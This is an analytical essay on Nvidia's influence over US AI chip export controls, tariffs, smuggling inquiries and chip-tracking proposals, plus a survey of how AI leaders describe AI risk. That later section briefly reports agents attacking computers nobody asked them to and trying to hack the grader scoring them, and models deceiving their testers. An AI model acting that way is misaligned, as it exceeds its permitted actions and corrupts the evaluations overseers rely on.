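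Structural power would lead officials to protect AI investment without being asked, and they would cite growth or share prices as the reason. Such power is hard to document because officials may not dare to make some proposals, which leaves no decision to study. Nvidia's policy defeats also help show how much influence it has, although a rule it failed to stop might have been harsher without that influence.

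### Export controls since 2022

US export controls require a licence to sell certain goods abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers them. The table lists the main decisions on AI chips.

| Date | Decision | What Nvidia wanted | What it got |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 | Licences for the best AI chips sold to China | To keep selling | Lost, but sold modified chips |
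| October 2023 | Tighter limits that caught the modified chips | To keep selling them | Lost, but designed the H20 |
| April 2025 | Licence required for the H20 | No new limit | Lost |
| May 2025 | Government drops the January rule on worldwide chip sales | Withdrawal | Won |
| July and August 2025 | H20 sales allowed for 15% of the revenue | Sales, preferably without a fee | Won permission, but few sales |
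| December 2025 | H200 sales allowed for a 25% charge | Sales of stronger chips | Won, with long delays |
| November 2026 | Limits on Chinese use of chips in other countries | Open sales outside China | Lost |
| December 2026 | Three bills in the House version of the defence bill | Looser controls | Losing, though Congress had not yet voted |

President Biden's advisers wanted to hold back Chinese military AI, and in 2022 and 2023 they overrode Nvidia's objections. The 2022 rule applied to chips that were both fast and quick at exchanging data. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), Nvidia responded by cutting the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and selling the results as the A800 and H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. BIS closed this gap in 2023 by relying on a measure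 called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of calculations per second × bits in each number

An H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit calculations a second, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368, just below one of the new thresholds, 2,400. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned in December 2023 that if a chip were redesigned around the limits, she would control it the next day, yet the H20 remained legal for sixteen more months. Nvidia kept part of the Chinese market mainly by designing chips that met the limits, and there is no public evidence that it softened the rules.

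The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put countries into three groups. The United States and 18 partners could buy AI chips freely, China, Russia and North Korea could buy almost none, and most others faced caps on their total computing power. Nvidia attacked the rule in public, and in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce it. Nvidia probably made little difference to that decision. Other technology companies and allied governments had also protested, the president was about to visit Gulf states that wanted to buy large numbers of chips, and his administration was already undoing Biden's AI policies.

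The case of the H20, Nvidia's chip for China, is mixed evidence of the company's influence. In April 2025 the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on H20 exports days after Huang had reportedly dined at Trump's Florida club, so his access did not prevent it. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion, mostly for chips it could no longer sell. Huang met Trump in July, and within days Nvidia announced that the licences would come. But that month the department also lifted its limits on exports of chip-design software to China, after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets. The software companies had nothing like Huang's access. AMD received permission for its own China chip at the same time as Nvidia. Trade bargaining therefore explains the reversal about as well as Huang's meeting does.

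Huang's access to Trump reduced the government's share of revenue from H20 sales to China. Trump said he had asked for 20% and Huang had talked him down to 15%. The reduction hardly mattered because Chinese officials raised security concerns about the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025. Chinese officials also effectively blacklisted another chip Nvidia had designed for China. When China approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox in 2020, it required Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of GPUs, so an American ban can put the company in breach of Chinese terms.

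### The H200, the best evidence of influence

ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that Trump discussed chip purchases with China's president, Xi Jinping, in October 2025, but did not discuss Nvidia's most advanced Blackwell chips. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that his senior advisers had talked him out of raising them. In December, days after meeting Huang again, Trump allowed sales of the H200 to China. The H200's total processing performance (TPP) is more than six times the H20's.

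Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* credits the softening of US chip export controls to campaigning by Huang and by David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI. BISI's *Trump Reverses US AI Chip Export Policy to China* gives the main rival explanation, that China's restrictions on mineral exports pushed Washington to soften the controls. This fits the summer of 2025 well but December less well, because Beijing didn't seem to want the H200 very much. The Congressional Research Service had reported in September that China was pressing for access to high-speed memory, which Huawei needs for its own chips.

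China then took months to let the H200 in. A Commerce Department official told Congress in February 2026 that Nvidia had not sold one to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, called exports "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent under Chinese import licences came in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) adds that each company had to keep most of its US-approved allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside mainland China. If Beijing had bargained hard for the H200, it would probably have let its companies buy sooner. But Sacks already favoured spreading American chips widely, so Huang may have strengthened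 an ally more than he changed anyone's mind.

In December 2025 Congress also dropped the Gain AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before Chinese ones. Nvidia led the lobbying against it with White House support, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Microsoft and Amazon reportedly favoured the bill, which would have given them first claim on scarce chips. Nvidia therefore beat two of its largest customers, whose investment officials should be most anxious to protect, according to Lindblom's theory. Nvidia seems to have won through its access to officials, helped by a president who wanted the sales.

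The 25% charge shows how far officials went to make the deal possible. US law bars fees connected with export licences, and the Constitution bars taxes on exports. The administration therefore required Chinese-bound chips made in Taiwan to pass through the United States for a security test, and charged an import tariff when they arrived. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) finds arguments for and against the legality of this arrangement. A court might accept the tariff because it could in theory apply to some chips for domestic use, and would not apply to chips made in America and sold to China. But the broad exemptions for domestic use make the tariff look like a payment for export licences. Nvidia has little reason to sue, because the government could deny the licences if Nvidia won.

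Kessler pressed BIS staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Sales eventually reached $2.4 billion in the quarter to October 2026. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia then stopped shipping, five days after Huang resigned and while Kress was running the company.

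Structural power is a poor explanation for these decisions because the US economy doesn't depend on selling AI chips to China, however much it depends on data centres at home. The $2.4 billion was about 2% of Nvidia's revenue. Over a full year, sales at that rate would add $7.2 billion to US output, or 0.02% of GDP, assuming a 75% margin and counting all the profit as American. With chips in short supply, Nvidia could probably have used the same factory capacity to make chips for other customers anyway.

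### The turn against Nvidia in late 2026

BIS announced a new rule on 15 November 2026, three days after Huang resigned. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that chip sales now need a licence if the seller knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing to Chinese-headquartered companies. That is about 760 H200s, far fewer than a large training run needs. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, except for qualifying American-owned buyers. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule but restores some of its focus on Chinese companies using chips abroad.

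The rule was probably in preparation before the scandal, because one this detailed is hard to write in a few days. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," said a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026). This suggests that the White House no longer wanted to leave the subject to BIS, which had been approving H200 sales, though the announcement does not explain why other agencies wrote the rule.

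Congress went further in the annual defence bill. The House's final version contains the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; the Chip Security Act, which covers chip tracking; and the Match Act, which covers chipmaking equipment. The Business Times reported on 9 December that the bill was on track to pass within days. The scandal sped this up, but legislators had begun moving the three measures into the bill by July, when Beijing denounced them (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

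Culpepper's distinction between quiet and prominent issues fits Nvidia's case well. The company won in 2025, when few voters had heard of the Gain AI Act. A year later it was losing, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was testifying on television. At the Senate hearing on 3 December, the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, told Huang that he didn't care "how indispensable you or others think you are" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accused Huang of boosting profits at the expense of national security.

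Trump may accept the new limits in exchange for keeping Huang. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, predicted a similar bargain in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). He gave at least two of the measures as much as a 65% chance of passing. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution thought Trump would have to sign because he wants the money for defence.

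### The security case and Nvidia's case

The security case for export controls rests on China's shortage of computing power. A country's stock of accelerators limits how many advanced models it can train and how many people, including soldiers and intelligence officers, can use them. Chinese factories cannot make enough good chips, partly because separate controls deny them the best equipment and memory. BISI estimates that Huawei's best chips reach 60% to 70% of the H200's performance and that Huawei can make hundreds of thousands of them, against Nvidia's millions. Every H200 sold to China therefore eases a shortage that the country cannot quickly fix. Licensing sales only to civilian buyers offers limited reassurance, because Chinese policy deliberately shares civilian technology with the military and American officials have trouble inspecting buyers. CSIS's *Export Controls* also reports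 a concern that chips made for China use up manufacturing capacity that could have served American customers.

Nvidia's case is about who builds the world's AI industry in the long term. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang argued that the United States is best served when the world's AI infrastructure runs on American technology, and that American buyers should get the newest chips first and in the largest numbers. According to Built In, roughly half the world's AI developers are in China. If they write for CUDA, their software runs best on American chips, even when companies in Africa or South America use it. If they cannot buy Nvidia's chips, they will tune their models for Huawei's, and Huawei will have a protected home market to pay for its research. In April 2026, Huang called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis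 News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

The two sides disagree most about whether sales would slow China's own chip industry. The Congressional Research Service notes that China adopted a national plan for chip self-sufficiency in 2014, long before the controls. The Chinese government also discouraged purchases of the H20 when the U.S. government allowed them. These policies suggest that China would keep a market for Huawei whatever Nvidia sold, which is a serious problem for Nvidia's argument. But Sacks has estimated that Chinese AI was only three to six months behind after several years of controls. Supporters of controls can reply that the gap would have been smaller without them, though nobody can check that.

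The quantities so far are also small. If each H200 cost around $27,000, the $2.4 billion would have bought about 90,000 of them, or less than half a percent of the world's AI computing capacity in May. The case for controls is stronger when sales are large and the chips are newer, or if the next two or three years of AI development will matter more than the following ten. Nvidia profits if it wins this argument, which is a reason to check its claims carefully but doesn't make the software part of the argument less plausible.

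### Tariffs and lobbying budgets

Tariff policy offers better evidence of structural power. President Trump raised tariffs on most imports in 2025 but exempted servers and chips, along with phones and laptops. *The AI Boom Is Being Fueled by Imports* (Lincicome, Carrillo Obregon and Smitson, 2026) shows that AI-related goods were still entering the country almost tariff-free the following spring. US companies were buying computers at a rate of $325 billion a year in late 2025 and import about 90% of such equipment. A 20% tariff, the rate on most Taiwanese goods at the time, would have cost them up to $58 billion a year, though the true figure would have been lower because many servers come from Mexico under a trade agreement.

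The president's proclamation of a 25% chip tariff in January 2026 found that chip imports threatened national security, but it exempted chips for data centres in the United States, which are the largest buyers. The administration strongly favours tariffs, so it must have had a good reason for the exemption, most likely fear of damaging the AI boom. But the hyperscalers and Apple benefited at least as much as Nvidia, so the influence belongs to the whole industry. Lincicome and colleagues, who oppose tariffs generally, ask how many other industries would have grown with the same treatment.

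Lobbying spending explains little of Nvidia's influence on government policy. Nvidia's federal disclosures show about $640,000 in 2024 and several million dollars in 2025, while Meta spent more than $24 million in 2024. Nvidia earned $5 million about every ten minutes in the quarter to October 2026. The disclosures leave out gifts such as Nvidia's donations to Trump's inauguration and White House ballroom, and they don't measure the value of direct access to the president. Nvidia's lobbying spending probably rose so quickly because the company had come to need more from Washington.

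### Smuggling and Megaspeed

Smugglers have moved many Nvidia chips to China through third countries. Huang told the Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). Much of the attention is on Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company whose former executive is the woman at the centre of the scandal over Huang's relationships. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025 (Evertiq, *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed*, 2026).

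On 8 December the Department of Justice alleged further ties between Megaspeed and chip smuggling (Scribner 2026, *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*). The alleged scheme involved billions of dollars (Farrell 2026, *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme*). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Malaysia and Singapore have their own inquiries, and a Chinese national faces charges over 917 smuggled servers (Tom's Hardware, *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*). If each server held eight GPUs, as many AI servers do, they would contain about 7,300 chips.

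Huang testified that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so. His belief does not settle whether Nvidia broke the export rules. A seller can break them if it knows its goods are going to a forbidden user, and "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability. Investigators will therefore want to know which warning signs Nvidia's staff saw before June 2025. Huang could have been sincere while others in the company had good reason to doubt his belief.

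The inquiries also test the protection Trump offered. They have continued since Huang's return, and the Senate committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December. The Justice Department's allegations concern Megaspeed, and it is still unknown whether the government would bring a case against Nvidia itself.

### Governing AI through chips

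*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) made an early general argument that governments could regulate AI through its hardware. Large AI systems need many specialised chips, which very few companies make and which governments can find, count and withhold far more easily than data or software. Officials could use their oversight of chips to see who is training large models, steer computing power towards beneficial uses, or enforce limits on dangerous ones. The proposals range from a registry of chip owners to hardware that won't take part in a very large training run without approval from several parties. The paper also warns that such controls could invade privacy and concentrate power, and suggests limiting them to very large-scale computing.

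The Chip Security Act takes up a modest version of this. As Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) explains, its drafters considered inspections, written declarations by companies and location signals from the chips themselves. The last method rests on a physical limit. A trusted computer sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the time taken puts a limit on the distance:

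distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip responds to a computer in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, it is at most 200 kilometres away, because the signal has to make a round trip. A response from a chip in Guangzhou, 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can make a chip appear further away by delaying its response, but cannot make it appear closer. The method fails if someone extracts the key. It also can't locate a chip that never connects, although the failure to connect is a reason to investigate. Nor does it stop Chinese companies from renting chips that are legally in Malaysia.

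Nvidia publicly objected to built-in kill switches in an August 2025 statement titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* It argued that hackers and hostile governments could find such a feature and use it against hospitals or banks. It cited the Clipper chip, which the US government promoted in 1993 to let officials decode private calls. Within about a year, the researcher Matt Blaze had found a way to defeat the chip's eavesdropping feature. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to object. Chinese regulators had just questioned it about tracking features in its H20 chip, and foreign buyers may avoid chips that the US government can control.

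These arguments are strong against remote shutdown but weaker against location checks, which give nobody control of the chip. Nvidia's own Fleet Intelligence software, which Huang described to the Senate as a tool against smuggling, can help show where chips are, although customers choose whether to install it. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had said in private, "yeah, of course we can do this." In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the same requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine, so Foster is the only source for the private remark. If he is right, the company let its trade association voice a doubt that its own engineers did not share. This is ordinary lobbying, and it works because legislators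 cannot check the engineering themselves.

### Is one dominant supplier easier to regulate?

A government can control AI hardware more easily when one company designs most of it. In April 2025 the Commerce Department stopped nearly all sales of the H20 chip by sending Nvidia a letter. If there had been twenty chipmakers of similar size, officials would have had to find every comparable product, and some small firms might have risked ignoring the order. Nvidia has far more to lose because it earns over $65 billion in profit a quarter and needs American permission to sell in much of the world. It has also created positions for a chief compliance officer and a vice president of global intelligence, which a start-up could not afford.

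Nvidia's rivals already supply around 40% of the world's AI computing, so rules aimed at Nvidia alone would miss much of it. TSMC would be a better point of control because it makes nearly all the leading chips designed outside China, and the United States already uses that control against Huawei. Neither Nvidia nor TSMC can see everything that happens after a sale. Huang told senators that "no company alone can stop smuggling", a claim that serves his interests but is supported by the Megaspeed allegations. The November rule therefore puts much of the burden on the many data centre operators and resellers.

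Nvidia's dominance also gives it an advantage in shaping the rules. It knows the most about what its chips can do, and it was quick to find gaps in the export rules in 2022 and 2023. Because it sells most of the affected product, it gets most of the benefit from a weaker rule, so it gains more from lobbying than any firm in a crowded market would. The revenue deals create a separate problem, because a government that takes 25% of licensed sales loses money whenever it refuses a licence. On quarterly sales of $2.4 billion, that is at most $600 million, which is small for the US Treasury but still an odd incentive for the officials who decide what is too dangerous to sell.

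## How industry leaders describe AI risk

Jensen Huang has a much larger financial stake in AI than the officials who license his chips, and since the start of 2026 he has told the public that predictions of catastrophe are wrong. Critics link the two, arguing that AI industry leaders play down the danger because they profit from continued spending on AI, and talk of grave danger could lead governments or customers to cut it. Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) states that Huang can sell more chips the more AI grows and the fewer restrictions it faces.

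### Does talk of danger cost Nvidia money?

Huang has a financial stake in AI spending. He was worth $144 billion when Nvidia reached a value of $4 trillion in July 2025, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain — Jensen vs. Dario* (2025). If nearly all of that wealth was in Nvidia shares, he owned about 3.6% of the company.

It is less clear whether warnings about AI threaten the spending. On Saturday 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development, which Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX endorsed. The following Monday, Nvidia's shares fell 3.4% as investors worried that spending would slow, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026). Nvidia was probably worth more than $5 trillion by then, so the fall reduced its market value by at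 least $170 billion, including about $6 billion from Huang's stake if he still held the same share.

Nvidia's customers reacted much less than investors did. In late October, six weeks after Amodei's essay, the four largest hyperscalers still forecast more capital expenditure for the year than they had in January. Investors had sold because a slowdown looked possible, not because AI looked dangerous. Warnings without limits on AI might even raise spending, since a government that thinks AI is powerful enough to be dangerous will want to have it before its rivals do. President Trump wrote "Whoever wins AI, WINS" online a week after the essay.

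The argument is weakest in its last step, from having a motive to acting on it, because other leaders also profit from AI spending and several of them describe the risk as grave.

### What Huang has said

Huang's public dispute with Amodei began over Amodei's prediction that AI could replace up to half of entry-level office workers within five years. Nolan (2025) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything* that Huang, at a technology conference in Paris in June 2025, said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said. Huang claimed Amodei thought AI was so frightening, expensive and powerful that only Anthropic should build it. Huang said companies should develop AI openly and not "in a dark room". Anthropic replied that Amodei had never claimed that only his company could build safe AI, and that he had proposed a national transparency standard that would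 also cover Anthropic.

A month later, Huang gave Axios his reasons. He said that if people had no new ideas, higher productivity would mean fewer workers, and Amodei would be right. But he argued that history shows people who can do more find more to do, as they did after farms mechanised. Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, answered that companies building the technology have a duty to discuss its effects openly, which defends the warning but doesn't address the historical argument. A better answer is that displaced farm workers moved to jobs the machines couldn't do, so the history of farming is a poor guide if AI can also do the new jobs. According to Axios, Huang and Amodei both expect AI to become smarter than humans soon.

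In an interview on the podcast *No Priors*, recorded shortly before the January 2026 launch of Vera Rubin, Huang called pessimism about AI "extremely hurtful", according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang wants the AI doom and gloom to stop*. He said that when 90% of the messaging is about the end of the world, it scares people away from investments that would make AI safer and more useful, according to Slashdot's *Jensen Huang Says AI Doomerism Has 'Done a Lot of Damage'* (2026). He also said that chief executives who press governments for rules are "obviously" advocating for themselves, but he didn't apply this to himself.

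In May, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that some chief executives have a "God complex" about AI and that their warnings can cause shortages of essential workers (Ma, 2026, *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'*). For example, in 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better. Hospitals still need radiologists ten years later, and students who took his advice would have made a mistake.

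By July, Huang was calling the idea that AI would end humanity "complete nonsense". He told Axios (*Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist*, 2026) that Washington should stop letting "science fiction" influence policy and should consult more than "one or two" chief executives. He said overreaction would slow AI adoption and weaken the United States, and that some companies hoped for regulations "to their advantage".

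His September statements came quickly, and they don't all point the same way.

| Date | Occasion | What Huang said |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 September | Goldman Sachs conference | The security industry talks so much about AI threats because it has products to launch |
| 14 September | All-In Summit, Los Angeles | Doom predictions are "not grounded in science", but companies that feel out of control should pause or pace their work |
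| 15 September | Dreamforce, San Francisco | "We don't need any new laws" |
| 20 September | CBS interview | There is a "0% chance" that the world will end by 2030 |

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang took a call from Trump on stage at the All-In Summit. Trump called fears about AI "a hoax", and Huang credited him with seeing through the complexities. But Huang also praised Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic over the risks of AI, for his "great courage" (Scribner, 2026, *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*). Huang said companies should take whistleblowers seriously, and that the panic had created a false choice between speed and safety.

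Stanciuc (2026), in *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*, reports that Amodei argued for slowing down and Huang argued against new laws on the same stage. Hong (2026) quotes Huang's fuller explanation to CBS in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*. Huang said safety concerns were legitimate, but he saw safety as an engineering problem that companies should assign more engineers to. In his view, existing law could hold companies to account, and the industry should go "as fast as we can, but not faster than we should". He said the people spreading fear made no sense to him, "so they must be doing it for ulterior reasons", although he didn't know what those were.

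Dina (2026) argues in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* that Huang's position hardened. The article dates Huang's remark about pausing to August, but he made it on 14 September, four days before CBS released the first excerpt of its interview. He could have changed his mind in four days, but the two remarks are also compatible, because someone can be certain the world will survive until 2030 and still want a badly run company to stop.

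Huang's figure of zero is hard to defend on his own terms, because engineers who take safety seriously don't claim it. Aviation regulators aim for a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system less than once in a billion flight hours. Huang's comparison with ordinary engineering also assumes that the system being tested won't try to manipulate the result. That is true of a chip, which Nvidia can simulate for months before manufacturing it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" that was scoring them. Engineers may well solve that problem, but checking such a system is not much like checking a chip.

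Huang was partly right when he told CBS that the other companies were "asking to be relieved of the laws we do have". He probably meant competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. In his essay, Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. But he also asks governments to require outside evaluators at every leading company, which would be a new rule, and in November he proposed a whole law.

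In early October, *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei's AI warnings at the White House* (Stan, 2026) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huang had challenged Amodei in person and led a push to rename AI "super intelligence". Someone trying to make AI sound harmless would be unlikely to choose that name. Huang wants people to think AI is both extremely powerful and safe, the combination that sells the most chips.

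### Leaders with similar stakes who warn of danger

Amodei depends on continued AI spending nearly as much as Huang does. Anthropic runs partly on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia is one of its investors. Yet he wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of misbehaving agents might take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A year earlier, he put the chance that AI would go "really, really badly" at 25%.

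Amodei also says the danger is manageable. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he warned against "doomerism", by which he meant both believing that disaster is inevitable and thinking about risk in a "quasi-religious way". Some people who think an AI takeover is likely read this as dismissing a reasoned view. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, he wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small", and that stopping AI development would be neither feasible nor desirable.

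Altman has been less consistent, though his view of what governments should do has changed much more than his description of the danger. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2023 he asked the Senate to create an agency that would license powerful models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous". In September 2026 he agreed with Amodei on the "need to pace the frontier", according to Hindustan Times' *AI 'doomsday' debate* (2026). In late November he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

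The next table compares estimates from people in the industry with those from people who have left. The estimates for the three who left come from *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026).

| Person | Position | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jensen Huang | Runs Nvidia | 0% chance that the world ends by 2030 |
| Dario Amodei | Runs Anthropic | 25% chance that things go very badly |
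| Elon Musk | Runs SpaceX, which owns an AI lab | About 20% chance of annihilation (2025) |
| Evan Hubinger | Leads alignment science at Anthropic | Over 10% chance of extinction within ten years |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Left Google in 2023 | 10% to 50% chance that AI destroys humanity |
| Paul Christiano | Left OpenAI in 2021 | 50% chance of doom soon after AI reaches human level |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Left OpenAI in 2024 | About 80% chance that AI kills everyone |

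These estimates cover different events and periods. Huang's figure of zero applies to 2030 and mainly contradicts Coxon, who said that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". It is compatible with most of the other estimates. But in July Huang called the end of humanity nonsense without giving a date, which contradicts all of them.

Investors and officials have mostly agreed with Huang. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that the movement for AI regulation contained "Baptists" and "bootleggers". The economist Bruce Yandle coined the phrase for alliances like the one behind bans on Sunday alcohol sales, which preachers supported on moral grounds and bootleggers supported because the bans removed legal competition. In Andreessen's version, the bootleggers are AI executives who want rules that keep start-ups out. David Sacks, the investor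 who became Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

Andreessen and Sacks also have financial interests in AI, so if a financial stake disqualifies Amodei's warnings, it disqualifies their replies too. Andreessen's firm invests in the start-ups that such rules would burden. In late 2025 the *New York Times* reported that Sacks had hundreds of investments in AI-related companies, and his spokeswoman denied any conflict of interest.

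### Four explanations

Profiting from AI spending doesn't always lead people to deny AI's dangers, since Amodei, Altman and Musk profit from it and don't deny them. A financial motive for playing down risk is more plausible for Nvidia, because Nvidia and the labs gain from different things. Suppose five labs each spend $40 billion a year on chips for training, mainly to keep up with one another. If all five agree to halve that spending, each saves $20 billion a year without falling behind the others, and chipmakers lose $100 billion in annual sales.

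In a similar case, US tobacco companies offered in 1969 to stop advertising on television and radio if Congress protected them from competition law. Congress banned the advertisements from 1971, which saved the companies a lot of money they had mostly spent on taking customers from each other. Broadcasters lost the revenue and challenged the ban in court. On this view, Huang is in the broadcasters' position. This explains why he and Amodei disagree about a slowdown, and even why Huang talks about relief from existing laws. It doesn't explain his praise for Coxon, his advice that a company out of control should pause, or his accusation that two labs in which Nvidia owns shares acted in bad faith.

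AI companies have an interest in playing up risk. Warnings that a model could end the world also make it sound capable of business tasks such as accounting, and strict rules are easier for a large lab to satisfy than for a small one. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public by telling investors about a possible $30 trillion market. Amodei's essay says that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, suspects that companies also benefit because stories about the apocalypse draw attention away from data centres and AI weapons.

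Commercial interest doesn't fully explain the warnings, because they started before the companies had anything to gain. Alexander found a 62-page transcript from October 2013 in which Amodei, who didn't work in technology at the time, debated the risk of superintelligence. In 2017, four years before Anthropic existed, Amodei was an OpenAI employee and hired a lawyer who proposed a coalition of labs to avert an arms race. Calling for slower development two months before a share sale is also a strange way to excite investors, since AI shares fell on the next trading day. Altman and Musk endorsed the call even though their labs were behind and slowing everyone protects the leader. A slowdown could give them time to catch up, but an explanation that fits both support and opposition predicts very little.

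If industry leaders sincerely believe what they say about AI risk, they should say much the same thing before and after they acquire a stake in AI, and some should say it even when it costs them money. Amodei's statements have stayed much the same. Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in Anthropic shares, and Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI although it could have cost him $2 million. Huang's sincerity is harder to test because he has run Nvidia since 1993 and has never discussed AI without a stake in it. Erik Gordon of the University of Michigan told Axios that Huang is "talking his own book" but is also "genuinely a techno-optimist", which seems right.

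Sincere people can still be influenced by money, though, because their interests affect what they come to believe. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of students the same file about a motorcycle accident and asked them to settle the injured rider's claim. They also asked each student to guess what a judge would award, and paid for accuracy. When students knew which side they represented before reading the file, their guesses were about $18,500 apart, and 28% of the pairs failed to settle. When they learned their side only after reading, the gap was about $6,900, and 6% failed to settle. The students had no reason to lie about their guesses, so they had apparently interpreted the evidence in their own side's favor.

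The work AI leaders do probably affects which dangers they notice, but it doesn't determine how large they think those dangers are. Nvidia checks chips against an exact specification, and Huang regards safety as engineering and verification. Anthropic studies models that sometimes deceive their testers, and Amodei's essay relies heavily on one such incident. But people who did similar work also disagree. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, for developing the methods behind modern AI. Hinton and Bengio are among the most worried people in the field, while LeCun, who now runs an AI company, says he isn't worried.

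Sincere belief best explains Amodei's warnings, though commercial interest may have influenced his choice of remedy, which leaves his company's position intact. Huang's optimism is probably also sincere, but commercial interest seems to explain his certainty better. No public evidence about AI supports a figure of exactly zero, and Huang gave it in the week after the call for a slowdown. None of the explanations fits Altman's changes on regulation well, though he tends to ask for rules when public concern is high.

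### Surveys and company filings

A few famous executives are a poor sample of opinion in the AI field. Alexander cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Most were academics without company ties. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. This is strong evidence against the idea that companies invented the concern.

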